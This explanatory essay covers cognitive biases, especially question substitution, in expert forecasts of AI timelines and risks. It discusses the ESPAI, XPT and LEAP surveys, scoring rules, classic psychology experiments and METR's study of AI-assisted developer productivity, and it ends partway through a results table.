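# Cognitive biases in forecasting AI outcomes, and how to elicit expert judgement that avoids them

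## What it means to forecast AI outcomes, and how a bias in a forecast can be shown

Forecasting AI outcomes means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some capability, or how likely some consequence of it is. Examples are when machines will be able to do all human work, and how probable it is that advanced AI ends in a catastrophe for humanity. Governments, investors and AI laboratories use these forecasts in their planning. Many of the forecasts rest on human judgement because nobody has a tested model, and psychologists have found that human judgement is prone to regular errors, which they call cognitive biases. Answers can shift with the wording of a question, a detailed story can seem more probable than a bare claim, and people may unknowingly answer an easier question in place of a hard one (question substitution). Elicitation protocols, which are fixed procedures for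 getting numerical estimates from experts and combining them, are meant to reduce such errors.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes four main forecasting methods: surveys of experts, crowd forecasting and prediction markets, models that project computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. It finds that estimates from all four have moved towards earlier dates. It also finds that nobody could yet check a method against the event itself, because no forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work) had resolved at the time of writing. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, under human checking, and its researchers do not present it as systematic, so it is more useful as an overview of the field than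 as evidence for any particular claim.

Three projects supply much of the evidence on what experts expect.

- **ESPAI.** AI Impacts, a research group, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, inviting researchers who had published at leading AI venues; Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, dates the publication of the latest round to September 2026. The questions concern when machines will manage particular tasks and all human work, and how good or bad the consequences will be.
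- **XPT.** The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. As Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* recounts, the organisers asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, some with deadlines a few years away and some reaching to 2100.
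- **LEAP.** The same institute began the monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 with 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute asks them how fast AI will improve, how widely people will use it, and what it will do to work, science and society.

### Probability forecasts and how to score them

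A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 100%. A single day's weather can't prove a forecast of "a 70% chance of rain tomorrow" right or wrong, because the forecast allows for a dry day. But we can judge a forecaster on her record over many days. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gave a 70% chance, about 20% of the days when she gave a 20% chance, and so on.

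Calibration is not enough. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is no help with the umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

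(*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven of them happen. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each of the seven and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. If she had said 90% every time to sound surer, or 50% to sound more cautious, her average would have been worse, at 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

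### A distribution over dates

To forecast when an event will happen, a forecaster states, for each future year, the chance that it will have happened by then. These chances form a curve that can only stay level or rise over time.

In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the organisers gave half the respondents three fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for a probability for each. They gave the other half three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for a number of years for each. They then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to each person's three points and averaged the curves (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Headlines usually report the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

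A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the event may never happen. Quoting only the year at which the chance reaches 50% also leaves out most of the curve. Readers can easily mistake "50% by 2050" for a prediction that the event will happen in 2050, though the same curve might put a fifth of the probability before 2035 and another fifth after 2100. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points instead, such as the years at which the chance reaches 20% and 80%.

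### Bias, noise and ignorance

Forecasts can miss for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Suppose five people forecast what percentage of taxi trips in a city will be driverless next year, and the answer turns out to be 20%. If they said 30, 35, 35, 35 and 40, they would roughly agree, but their average would be 15 points too high because of *bias*, which is error in a consistent direction. If they said 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35, their average would be exactly right, but most of them would be well off because of *noise*, which is scatter between judges or between one judge's answers on different days.

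The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance of the answers. That is 225 + 10 = 235 for the people who agree and 0 + 130 = 130 for the people who disagree. Averaging the answers of more judges of the same kind reduces noise but not bias. So wide disagreement among AI experts is not in itself evidence of bias. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on ESPAI's method points out that the predictions differ so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, but that this doesn't show whether the group's combined judgement is good.

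Ignorance is different from bias. Someone who knows only that a coin is fair says 50%, and no training or protocol will improve on that. An expert who spreads their probability for the arrival of human-level AI over eighty years may also be honestly reporting how little they know. But we can't tell from a single answer whether ignorance or bias produced it.

### Why AI questions are unusually hard

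Many of the outcomes are vaguely defined. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. AGI is even less clearly defined. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI or closely related concepts, ranging from systems that do most economically valuable work to systems that change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also separate the date when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from the date when it is widely used and the date when its effects appear in the economy. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

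ESPAI's organisers deal with this by defining their terms carefully. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The definition is clear enough for a survey, but it would still be hard to judge when machines could do *every* task.

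LEAP's organisers took another approach to a question about the general speed of AI progress: they let the panel decide the outcome. Panelists forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. These forecasts can be scored, but they predict the panel's choices rather than the speed itself. A panelist who feels sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25%, even if she thinks the rapid scenario is impossible by then. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the average answer as the probability of the rapid scenario. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, including in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), and the institute reworded its report, according to an update that accompanies its *Introducing LEAP*.

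AI forecasts also lack precedents, which sharper definitions would not fix. Forecasters can estimate how often new drugs pass their trials by counting past cases. But no machine has ever taken over all human work, so forecasters must argue about which past events, such as the Industrial Revolution or the spread of electricity, are similar enough to use, and their choice largely determines the forecast.

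People who forecast AI outcomes also get slow and infrequent feedback. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and they do this thousands of times. When the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the XPT's early questions, it had outcomes for 38 of the 172, and the next batch resolves in 2030. AI researchers know the technology but are not experts in forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues concede about their own respondents. With such rare feedback, they have little chance to become experts in forecasting too.

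### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The obvious way to show a bias is to collect forecasts on many questions, wait for the deadlines to pass, and check whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. If events that a group gave a 10% chance happen 30% of the time, the group underestimated their probability by 20 percentage points.

Showing that forecasts are biased takes many questions. One surprise is weak evidence, since one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated person puts at 10% should happen. The questions also need to be independent of each other. A single improvement in training may raise scores on several AI tests, and forecasters who failed to foresee it have made one mistake, however many questions it affected. Even a clear pattern of errors in one direction does not establish the cause. Forecasters may have relied too heavily on old scores, or they may not have known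 about an unpublished method.

The XPT's organisers hoped to find out whether a good short-run record is a reason to trust someone's long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the various long-run risks, none of them statistically significant. The more accurate and less accurate forecasters held much the same range of views, so listening only to the accurate ones would barely change the group's answer. This result does not show that short-run skill is useless for questions about 2100.

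Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts steer money, talent and regulation. If a government heeds a warning and prevents the disaster, the forecast scores badly even though it may have been reasonable at the time.

Anyone who has to make a decision now cannot use outcomes to check forecasts about 2100. If the question is whether humans will go extinct, nobody would ever be able to score a "yes", because nobody would be left.

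### Checking coherence

Researchers can compare answers with other answers today. Two questions that mean the same thing should get the same answer, whatever the truth turns out to be. Probabilities must also satisfy certain inequalities. For example, nobody can coherently think a catastrophe within 100 years is more likely than a catastrophe at any time, because the second includes the first.

ESPAI's organisers built this check into the survey by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so if two large groups that saw different wordings give clearly different answers, the wording caused the difference. AI Impacts lists the inconsistency of experts' answers across wordings among the survey's main weaknesses.

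A failure of this kind proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but it does not show which one, and both may be. Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Agreement between the answers does not prove that they are accurate either, because people can be coherent and still be too optimistic under both wordings.

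The questions also have to be equivalent in fact. ESPAI includes two similar-sounding questions, one about machines doing all *tasks* and another about machines taking over all *occupations*, called full automation of labour (FAOL). Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a respondent who fears a great war could give two different dates without being inconsistent.

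### Checking sensitivity

The opposite failure is to give the same answer to questions that should get different ones. Something is normally more likely to happen within a decade than within a year. If the risk is 0.1% in every year, for example, it comes to about 1% over ten years. People who give 1% for both the single year and the decade either believe that all the danger lies in the first year or are not answering a question about time. They may be answering an easier question, such as how worrying the subject feels.

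Bias can be harder to show in real cases. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI were randomly given one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause it. Another counted only outcomes caused by humans' inability to control AI systems, and the third counted only the next 100 years. AI Impacts reports that each version drew a median of 5% or 10%. It takes the similar numbers as a sign that the concern is robust, because researchers who put at least 5% on such an outcome within a century must put at least 5% on it overall. That inference is sound, but a sceptic can read the same numbers as a sign of bias, because adding a deadline or restricting the cause narrows the event, and one might expect the probability to drop.

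The medians cannot settle this. Perhaps the respondents think that nearly all of the danger falls within the century and comes from loss of control, in which case similar answers are correct. People also round, and someone whose considered figures were 6% without the deadline and 4.5% with it would probably write 5% both times. A sensitivity check is informative only if the researcher can say beforehand how much a coherent person's answer should change. Even then, it can show that a number does not measure what it is supposed to, but not what the right number is.

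## Question substitution and how it differs from other errors

In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that question substitution, which they called attribute substitution, underlies many errors of judgement. A person substitutes when she judges the quantity she was asked about, the target attribute, by using a related quantity that comes to mind more readily, the heuristic attribute.

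Kahneman (2002), in his Nobel Prize lecture *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. She may answer according to how easily she recalls quick break-ups. Common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, so her answer may be quite good. But if a friend's relationship ended last week, break-ups will come to mind more easily, though the proportion has barely changed.

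Kahneman began studying such shortcuts, or heuristics, with Amos Tversky in the early 1970s. Their 1974 review described three heuristics but did not define the term. The 2002 theory defines it without giving a fixed list, so any quantity that is related to the target and easy to judge could replace the target.

### How the exchange happens

Suppose you ask a woman leaving a restaurant how likely it is to still be open in five years. To answer properly, she would need to know its rent, its debts, and how often restaurants fail. She has none of this information at hand, but she has an immediate impression that her dinner was excellent. She converts the strength of that impression into a probability and answers "90%". People make such conversions easily. Kahneman and two colleagues interpreted jurors' awards of punitive damages similarly, as outrage converted into dollars.

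The diner knows that good restaurants often close, and she might have lowered her figure if she had stopped to think. In Kahneman's account, the error comes from System 1, which is quick and automatic thinking, and goes uncorrected when System 2, which is slower and can check System 1, fails to catch it. The substitute answer comes easily and feels relevant, so people have little reason to question it.

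An optical illusion works in much the same way. When two horses in a perspective drawing are the same size on the page, the one that seems farther away looks bigger. Viewers asked for the sizes on the page instead report how big the horses seem in the scene, even though they understand the difference. Painters and experienced photographers make this mistake less often because they have learned to see the flat picture.

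### Tom W.

In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky published an experiment in which the easy question and the hard one had different answers. It used a sketch of Tom W., a fictitious graduate student who was intelligent and orderly, liked corny puns and had little feel for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many graduate students each field had. A third group, psychology graduate students at major universities, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

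The researchers wrote the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so a field's resemblance to the sketch and its estimated size were negatively correlated (−0.65). They also gave the third group good reason to distrust the sketch, saying that a psychologist had written it when Tom was in high school, using personality tests of doubtful validity.

With invented numbers, the correct reasoning goes as follows. Suppose there are ten humanities students for every student of library science, and that a sketch like Tom's is twice as likely to describe a library science student. The odds that he studies library science rather than humanities are

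(1/10) × 2 = 1/5

so humanities is still five times as likely. If the sketch is worthless, the 2 becomes a 1 and only the sizes of the fields matter. The likelihood rankings should therefore have followed size, and so run against resemblance. In fact the average likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the average resemblance rankings.

That figure compares group averages over nine fields, and averages can hide a lot of disagreement. Kahneman answers that if participants had ranked the fields very differently, the averages would have bunched in the middle. The averages were widely spread, so most participants must have given similar rankings. He also reports that other tests of the same design were equally successful, although as an author of the theory he is not a neutral judge.

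### Happiness and dating

The easier question can also be one that the survey has just asked. Kahneman describes a 1988 study in which Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the correlation between the two answers was negligible. When the dating question came first, it was 0.66. On Kahneman's account, the dating question evoked a feeling about that part of life, which the students then used to answer the question about life as a whole. A 1991 study by Schwarz, Strack and Mai varied the question order in the same way, but asked about marital satisfaction instead of dating.

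The order of the questions cannot have changed how many dates the students had been on, so it must have changed how they worked out their answers. But they may not have substituted one question for the other. After talking about dating, they may have assumed the next question continued the same conversation. Or the first question may have reminded them of something that mattered to their happiness and that they would otherwise have overlooked. This makes the study weaker evidence of substitution than Tom W., where the researchers could judge the answers against the sizes of the fields. The 0.66 correlation also comes from a single student survey, conducted long before psychologists commonly registered predictions in advance.

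### Is it getting better, or is it good?

More recent experiments come closer to forecasting. In *Partisan bias, attribute substitution, and the benefits of an indirect format*, Comerford and Soll (2025) suspected that many people, when asked whether the economy is getting better, instead answer whether it is good now.

Comerford and Soll surveyed 518 Americans in April 2012. The economy was weak but recovering. Unemployment had fallen from 9% to 8.2% over the previous year and would be 7.5% a year later. One randomly chosen group answered directly whether the country's financial situation would get better or worse over the next year. The other group rated the present and the coming year separately, and the researchers calculated the trend from the two ratings. Of those who answered directly, 39% forecast improvement and 39% forecast decline. In the other group, 58% gave ratings that implied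 improvement and 6% gave ratings that implied decline.

The direct question also produced a much wider gap between the parties. On a scale from −1 (worse) to 1 (better), Democrats' average forecast was 0.85 higher than Republicans' when they answered directly, but only 0.16 higher when they rated the two years separately. Cheering for their own side doesn't explain the difference. Barack Obama, a Democrat, was president, so cheering should have made Democrats more optimistic on the direct question than in their separate ratings, but they were less optimistic. Random error doesn't explain it either, since errors in two separate ratings should have made the implied trends more evenly divided between "better" and "worse", but they were less evenly divided.

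In the next two experiments the same people answered both ways. Comerford and Soll asked 1,177 of them how far Donald Trump's approval rating had moved in a year, and another 507 how far Joe Biden's favourability rating had moved in three months. Each person gave a direct estimate of the change, *D*, and separate estimates of the earlier rating, *t*₁, and the later one, *t*₂. If people answer the question about change, *D* should match *t*₂ − *t*₁, and the general level of their two estimates should make no difference. Comerford and Soll fitted the equation

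*D* = *a* + *b*(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + *c*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2

and found that *c* was 0.58 for Trump and 0.42 for Biden, when it should have been zero. So take two people whose separate estimates imply the same change, but one of whom puts both ratings 10 points higher than the other does. On average her direct estimate of the change will be 4 to 6 points higher too.

The coefficient *b* was also well above zero, so people partly answered the question they were asked. Adding the level to the equation raised the share of variation it explained from 10% to 19% for Trump and from 40% to 44% for Biden. It is unlikely that the level only compensated for people's separate estimates being a poor measure of the change they believed in, because the level was almost uncorrelated with the implied change in both experiments.

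The separate estimates were also more accurate. The typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 18 to 10 points for Trump and from 28 to 16 for Biden. Democrats who answered directly thought that Biden's rating had risen by 19 points, when it had fallen by three. Comerford and Soll found the same pattern in economic forecasts from another 610 people. The effect appeared under several wordings, and they preregistered the two polling experiments. However, all of the experiments come from the same two researchers, who acknowledge that they tested accuracy on only five outcomes.

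### The bat-and-ball problem

The most famous example of question substitution is an arithmetic puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* gives a common explanation, which is that people quickly split the total into $1.00 and 10 cents and overlook the words "more than".

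De Neys, Rossi and Houdé tested this account in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013) with a second puzzle that leaves those words out: a magazine and a banana cost $2.90, the magazine costs $2, and what does the banana cost? According to the forum post *You May Already Be Aware of Your Cognitive Biases*, 98% of the 248 French university students solved the banana problem, so they could evidently subtract, but only 21% solved the standard one.

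De Neys and his colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people notice the substitution. Students who answered "10 cents" were less confident in that answer than in their answer about the banana, and the researchers concluded that people have some sense that they are substituting. Szollosi, Bago and colleagues (2017) investigated another explanation, that confidence depends on whether people try to verify their answer and how hard the task seems to them. If so, a doubtful student may sense that the puzzle is tricky without sensing that she has answered a different question. In either case, the doubt was too weak to make her change her answer.

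The error itself is solid. Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick, one of the two authors of the original theory, published 59 new studies in 2023 with 72,310 participants, most of them about this puzzle, according to the summary quoted in *Now here's a tour de force for ya* (2024). They tried increasingly blunt ways of getting people to correct themselves. The blog post *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) gives these results:

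| What people were told | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| Many people miss this problem, so be careful | From 13% to 23%; other warnings changed the rate by between −9 and +17 percentage points |
| The answer is not 10 cents | Up by 16 to 23 percentage points |
| Consider whether the answer could be 5 | More than doubled, but only to 31% |
| The answer is 5, so enter 5 | 77% entered it |

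The last row is weak evidence about reasoning, because some people who failed to copy out a 5 were surely joking or not paying attention. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) calls it unfortunate that no version offered money for a right answer, but says money probably would not have made the difference.

Another experiment is harder to attribute to carelessness. CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes how Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. A second group first tried to solve the puzzle themselves, and most arrived at the same two prices. Three-quarters of that group then tried to justify the claim that $100 and $10 differ by $100. They knew enough to catch the error, but after making it they misjudged the subtraction that would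 have exposed it.

People also seem to accept an answer that is roughly right. The success rate rose from 14% to 57% as Meyer and Frederick reduced the price difference between the bat and the ball. If the pair still costs $1.10 but the bat costs only 10 cents more, quick subtraction gives $1.00 for the ball and leaves 10 cents for the bat. That error is easy to spot because the bat should cost more than the ball.

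Some researchers doubt that the puzzle involves substitution at all. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, which infers how people think from the distribution of their errors, classifies the mistake as a wrong calculation, because intuitive guessing would be unlikely to lead most people to exactly the same number. Meyer and Frederick themselves found signs that most people get to 10 cents by subtracting. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd adds that people are often aware of subtracting.

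These findings rule out the idea that the whole process is hidden from the person, but they are compatible with a narrower form of the 2002 theory. People may know that they subtracted $1.00 from $1.10 and still not notice that this answers a different question. The puzzle is still a poor model for forecasting, because it has an exact answer that anyone can check in a few seconds, whereas the diner has nothing to check her 90% against.

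### Telling substitution apart from other errors

The diner could also have reached 90% in ways that do not involve substitution.

She might have misheard the question and thought you said five months. In that case her answer was sensible, and repeating the question would be enough to correct her. Kahneman considers whether the participants in his experiments also understood their questions differently, and concedes that in some cases they may have. In one study, people's probabilities for the winners of 20 basketball games had a correlation of 0.99 with their ratings of the teams' relative strength, and people could reasonably take a question about who will win as a question about who is stronger. But he thinks it very unlikely that educated people believe "probable" means "similar". Someone who substitutes one question for another could repeat the original correctly and would still not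 have answered it.

If you had first asked the diner whether the chance was above or below 95%, anchoring would have pulled her answer upwards, but she would still have been estimating the restaurant's chances of survival. Kahneman and Frederick's definition of substitution excludes anchoring because an anchor brings a particular value of the target attribute to mind and does not replace that attribute with another. The two errors can occur together. If the diner corrects her first impression, it may act as an anchor and she may adjust too little.

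A framing effect would appear if she gave the restaurant a 90% chance of staying open but a 30% chance of closing when asked the other way round. "Framing" describes a pattern in the answers, and substitution is one possible cause. Comerford and Soll's direct and separate questions produced a framing effect that substitution appears to explain. Other framing effects may occur without people answering an easier question. Most people refuse an even bet to win $150 or lose $100. Kahneman reports from informal experiments that they mildly prefer the same bet when he describes it as a choice between their present total wealth and an even chance of having $150 more or $100 less. His explanation is that the first description draws attention to the pain of losing, and the second makes the stakes look tiny compared with everything they own.

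Finally, the diner might say, "I can't see their accounts, so I'm going by how full it was on a Tuesday." She is using a deliberate proxy. As in substitution, she has replaced the hard question with an easier one, but she knows she has done it and can say so. Other people can then check how well full tables predict survival, and she can widen her estimate because the link is weak.

### Are the heuristics too vague to test?

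Before Kahneman and Frederick offered their definition, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had criticised this line of research in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996). He objected that researchers diagnosed errors by unnecessarily narrow standards of good reasoning, and that the heuristics they proposed were so vague that they "explain everything and nothing". If people can substitute any easy question, a researcher can always think of one that fits a strange answer.

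Kahneman accepts that the early descriptions were vague, but argues that the Tom W. study could have contradicted his theory. The researchers named the heuristic attribute beforehand, had a separate group judge it, and used a case in which the two theories predicted opposite results. He finds it surprising that critics did not acknowledge this evidence. He also responds to the argument that such errors disappear in some experiments, saying that people correct an intuitive answer if a rule they accept comes to mind in time, and that psychologists know something about when this happens. In one study, people made more use of base rates when told to think like statisticians than when told to think like psychologists.

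This seems a good answer for experiments that measure the heuristic attribute separately, but a weaker one for everyday uses of the idea. Comerford and Soll showed that answers about change depend on the general level, but they say they do not know which easier question people had in mind. It could have been "how does this make me feel?" or "what have I heard about it?" Gigerenzer's complaint also applies in full to someone who dismisses an opponent's forecast as "really" a report of the opponent's mood. He has offered no evidence, because he could say the same about any forecast he dislikes.

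### A test for substitution

To show that people are substituting, a researcher should name the suspected easier question in advance and then check three things.

1. **The answers follow the heuristic attribute.** One group answers the hard question about a set of cases and another group answers the easy one, and the researcher compares the results. A high correlation is not enough, because stronger basketball teams really do win more often. The cases should include some where the two questions have different correct answers, as they did for Tom W.
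2. **The answers ignore changes in the target attribute.** A sensitivity check can show this: the researcher changes something that ought to matter and sees whether the answers shift by enough. Separate groups should see the two versions, because Kahneman warns that people who see both can guess what the experiment is about. Answers that do not move at all are too much to demand, since a few attentive people can shift the average.
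3. **The respondents believe that they answered the original question.** They should be able to repeat it correctly and should present their number as an answer to it. If they repeat it wrongly, they misread it, and if they say that they used a stand-in, they used a proxy. People's accounts of their own reasoning are not always reliable, so this is the weakest of the three checks.

None of the experiments cleanly passes all three checks. The Tom W. experiment clearly passes the first two, but Kahneman infers the third from what psychology students can be expected to know. In the trend experiments, answers followed both the general level and the change, so people had substituted only in part. The bat-and-ball studies provide the best evidence on the third check, since many people defended their answer, but researchers still dispute whether the puzzle involves substitution.

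The first check also needs data that few surveys collect. If a survey asks AI experts how probable a catastrophe is but not how worried they feel, nobody can tell from the answers whether the experts reported their worry instead of estimating the probability.

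## Easier questions that can stand in for hard ones about AI

For many questions about AI, forecasters could answer an easier question instead. Five such substitutions seem especially likely, because the easier question resembles the hard one and people can answer it almost at once. The evidence for them is uneven. Psychologists have tested whether forecasters pay attention to deadlines, using political questions, and a randomised trial found that software developers misjudged how much AI sped them up. The case for the other three rests mostly on argument and on experiments about other subjects.

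### "When will AI do this job?"

To predict when AI will be able to replace a bookkeeper, a careful forecaster would list what bookkeepers do, including tasks missing from job descriptions, such as noticing that a supplier has billed twice for the same delivery. She would then estimate when machines will do each task reliably and cheaply. A much easier approach is to remember a chatbot explaining a tax rule in seconds and predict an early date because that was amazing.

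The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called a version of this error the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes his description of it as the assumption that research has been moving along a continuum towards full AI, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell finds the same assumption in descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much bigger.

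The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, offers a reason why people substitute easier questions for hard ones about AI. Someone who can caption a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" can also point to the baby and knows roughly how to pick it up. The image-labelling software of the time could produce the caption but couldn't do either of those things, and a collage of baby parts could fool it. Brooks (2017) argues in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* that people credit the machine with the general competence they would expect of a person who did the same task.

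An AI system's performance can be misleading when humans help it. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* reports that both of the large driverless-car services in San Francisco relied on remote staff who helped the cars every couple of minutes. A passenger impressed by the ride would have been judging the staff as well as the software.

Forecasters may also judge how hard a task is for AI by asking how hard it is for a person. This is a poor guide because of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that animals evolved sensing and movement over a very long time, so we do both without noticing how complicated they are, whereas deliberate reasoning evolved recently and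 feels like work. Mitchell sees the mistake in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 remark that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Such tasks include seeing that a child is about to run into the road, which relies on the kind of perception Moravec described as hard to give computers.

Mitchell and Brooks argue from examples. They did not measure how impressed forecasters were and compare that with the dates those forecasters gave. Someone who called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence may have had a theory about where language models were heading, and later models of the same kind did become far more general. Forecasters can also make the opposite error by assuming that what is easy for people is hard for machines, which again substitutes an easier question for the hard one. In 2021 Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation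 among the hardest things for machines, and by 2023 millions of people were conversing with chatbots.

Researchers could test for this substitution by giving AI experts the same facts about a bookkeeping system: its error rate on each task, its cost and how fast it has improved. Half of the experts, chosen at random, would also watch a video of the system's most striking success. Because the error rates already include that success, the video adds no information about how often the system succeeds. If the experts who watched it forecast earlier dates than the others, they would probably be answering, at least in part, the easier question of how impressive the system is.

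### "How likely is a catastrophe?"

People asked how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe have no past frequency to look up, but most know how worried they are and may answer from that feeling. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. In 2000 Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to rate the risks lower, although they had read nothing about them. They seem to have formed a general liking or dislike and used it to judge both risks and benefits. Some may instead have reasoned that society would not keep a very useful technology unless it was fairly safe.

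The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a similar substitution among serious forecasters. He helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. One question asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters felt the question was an attack on Israel, so they instead answered "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and said no. The best superforecasters listed several ways polonium could have got into the body, only one of which was an Israeli assassination, and so gave higher probabilities. According to Tetlock, the investigators did find evidence of polonium.

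Tetlock calls this attribute substitution, though his example is an anecdote without figures. It is still useful because the feeling pushed the forecasts down. Someone who resents talk of AI catastrophe, perhaps because she hears it as an attack on her profession, could make the same mistake as someone who is terrified.

People may also judge an event by how easily they can picture it, which Kahneman and Tversky called the simulation heuristic. In their best-known example, two men reach the airport half an hour late and miss their flights. One man's plane left on time, while the other's was delayed and left five minutes before he arrived. Most people expect the second man to be more upset, presumably because they can more easily imagine him catching his plane.

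That example concerns regret, but a 2005 study by David Raune, Andrew MacLeod and Emily Holmes comes closer to forecasting. They found that the more reasons anxious patients could think of why a bad event would happen, relative to reasons why it wouldn't, the more likely they judged it to be. But the correlation doesn't show which came first, and a person with good grounds for expecting something bad will also be able to list more reasons for it.

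How easily people can picture an AI outcome could again push their estimates of its probability up or down. Films have made robot armies easy to imagine, but a gradual loss of control through thousands of ordinary business decisions is much harder to picture, and someone who fails to picture it may give it a probability close to zero.

None of these studies asked AI forecasters about AI, so answering an easier question is only a plausible explanation of their forecasts. To test it, researchers need to change how worried people feel without changing the probability. They could ask AI experts how likely it is that a software error will shut down a particular power grid for a day within five years. All the experts would see the same technical description, but half would be told that the grid supplies their own region and half that it supplies a region of the same size abroad. Other groups would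 rate how worrying each version is and how easily they can picture it. If the experts gave higher probabilities for the grid in their own region, and the other groups rated that version more worrying, the experts were probably basing their estimates on their feelings.

### "How much faster does AI make this work?"

Forecasters who want to know how soon AI will speed up research or software development often ask people who already use it. Users know whether the work feels easier, but to know how much time they saved, they would have to know how long the same task would have taken without AI.

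METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment that measured both how long programming tasks took and what developers believed about that time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 16 developers who worked on large, mature open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience with their project. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to have AI allowed or forbidden, which gave 136 tasks with AI and 110 without.

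METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available during the study, from February to June 2025. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accurate predictions.

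| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecasts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Economists' forecasts | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

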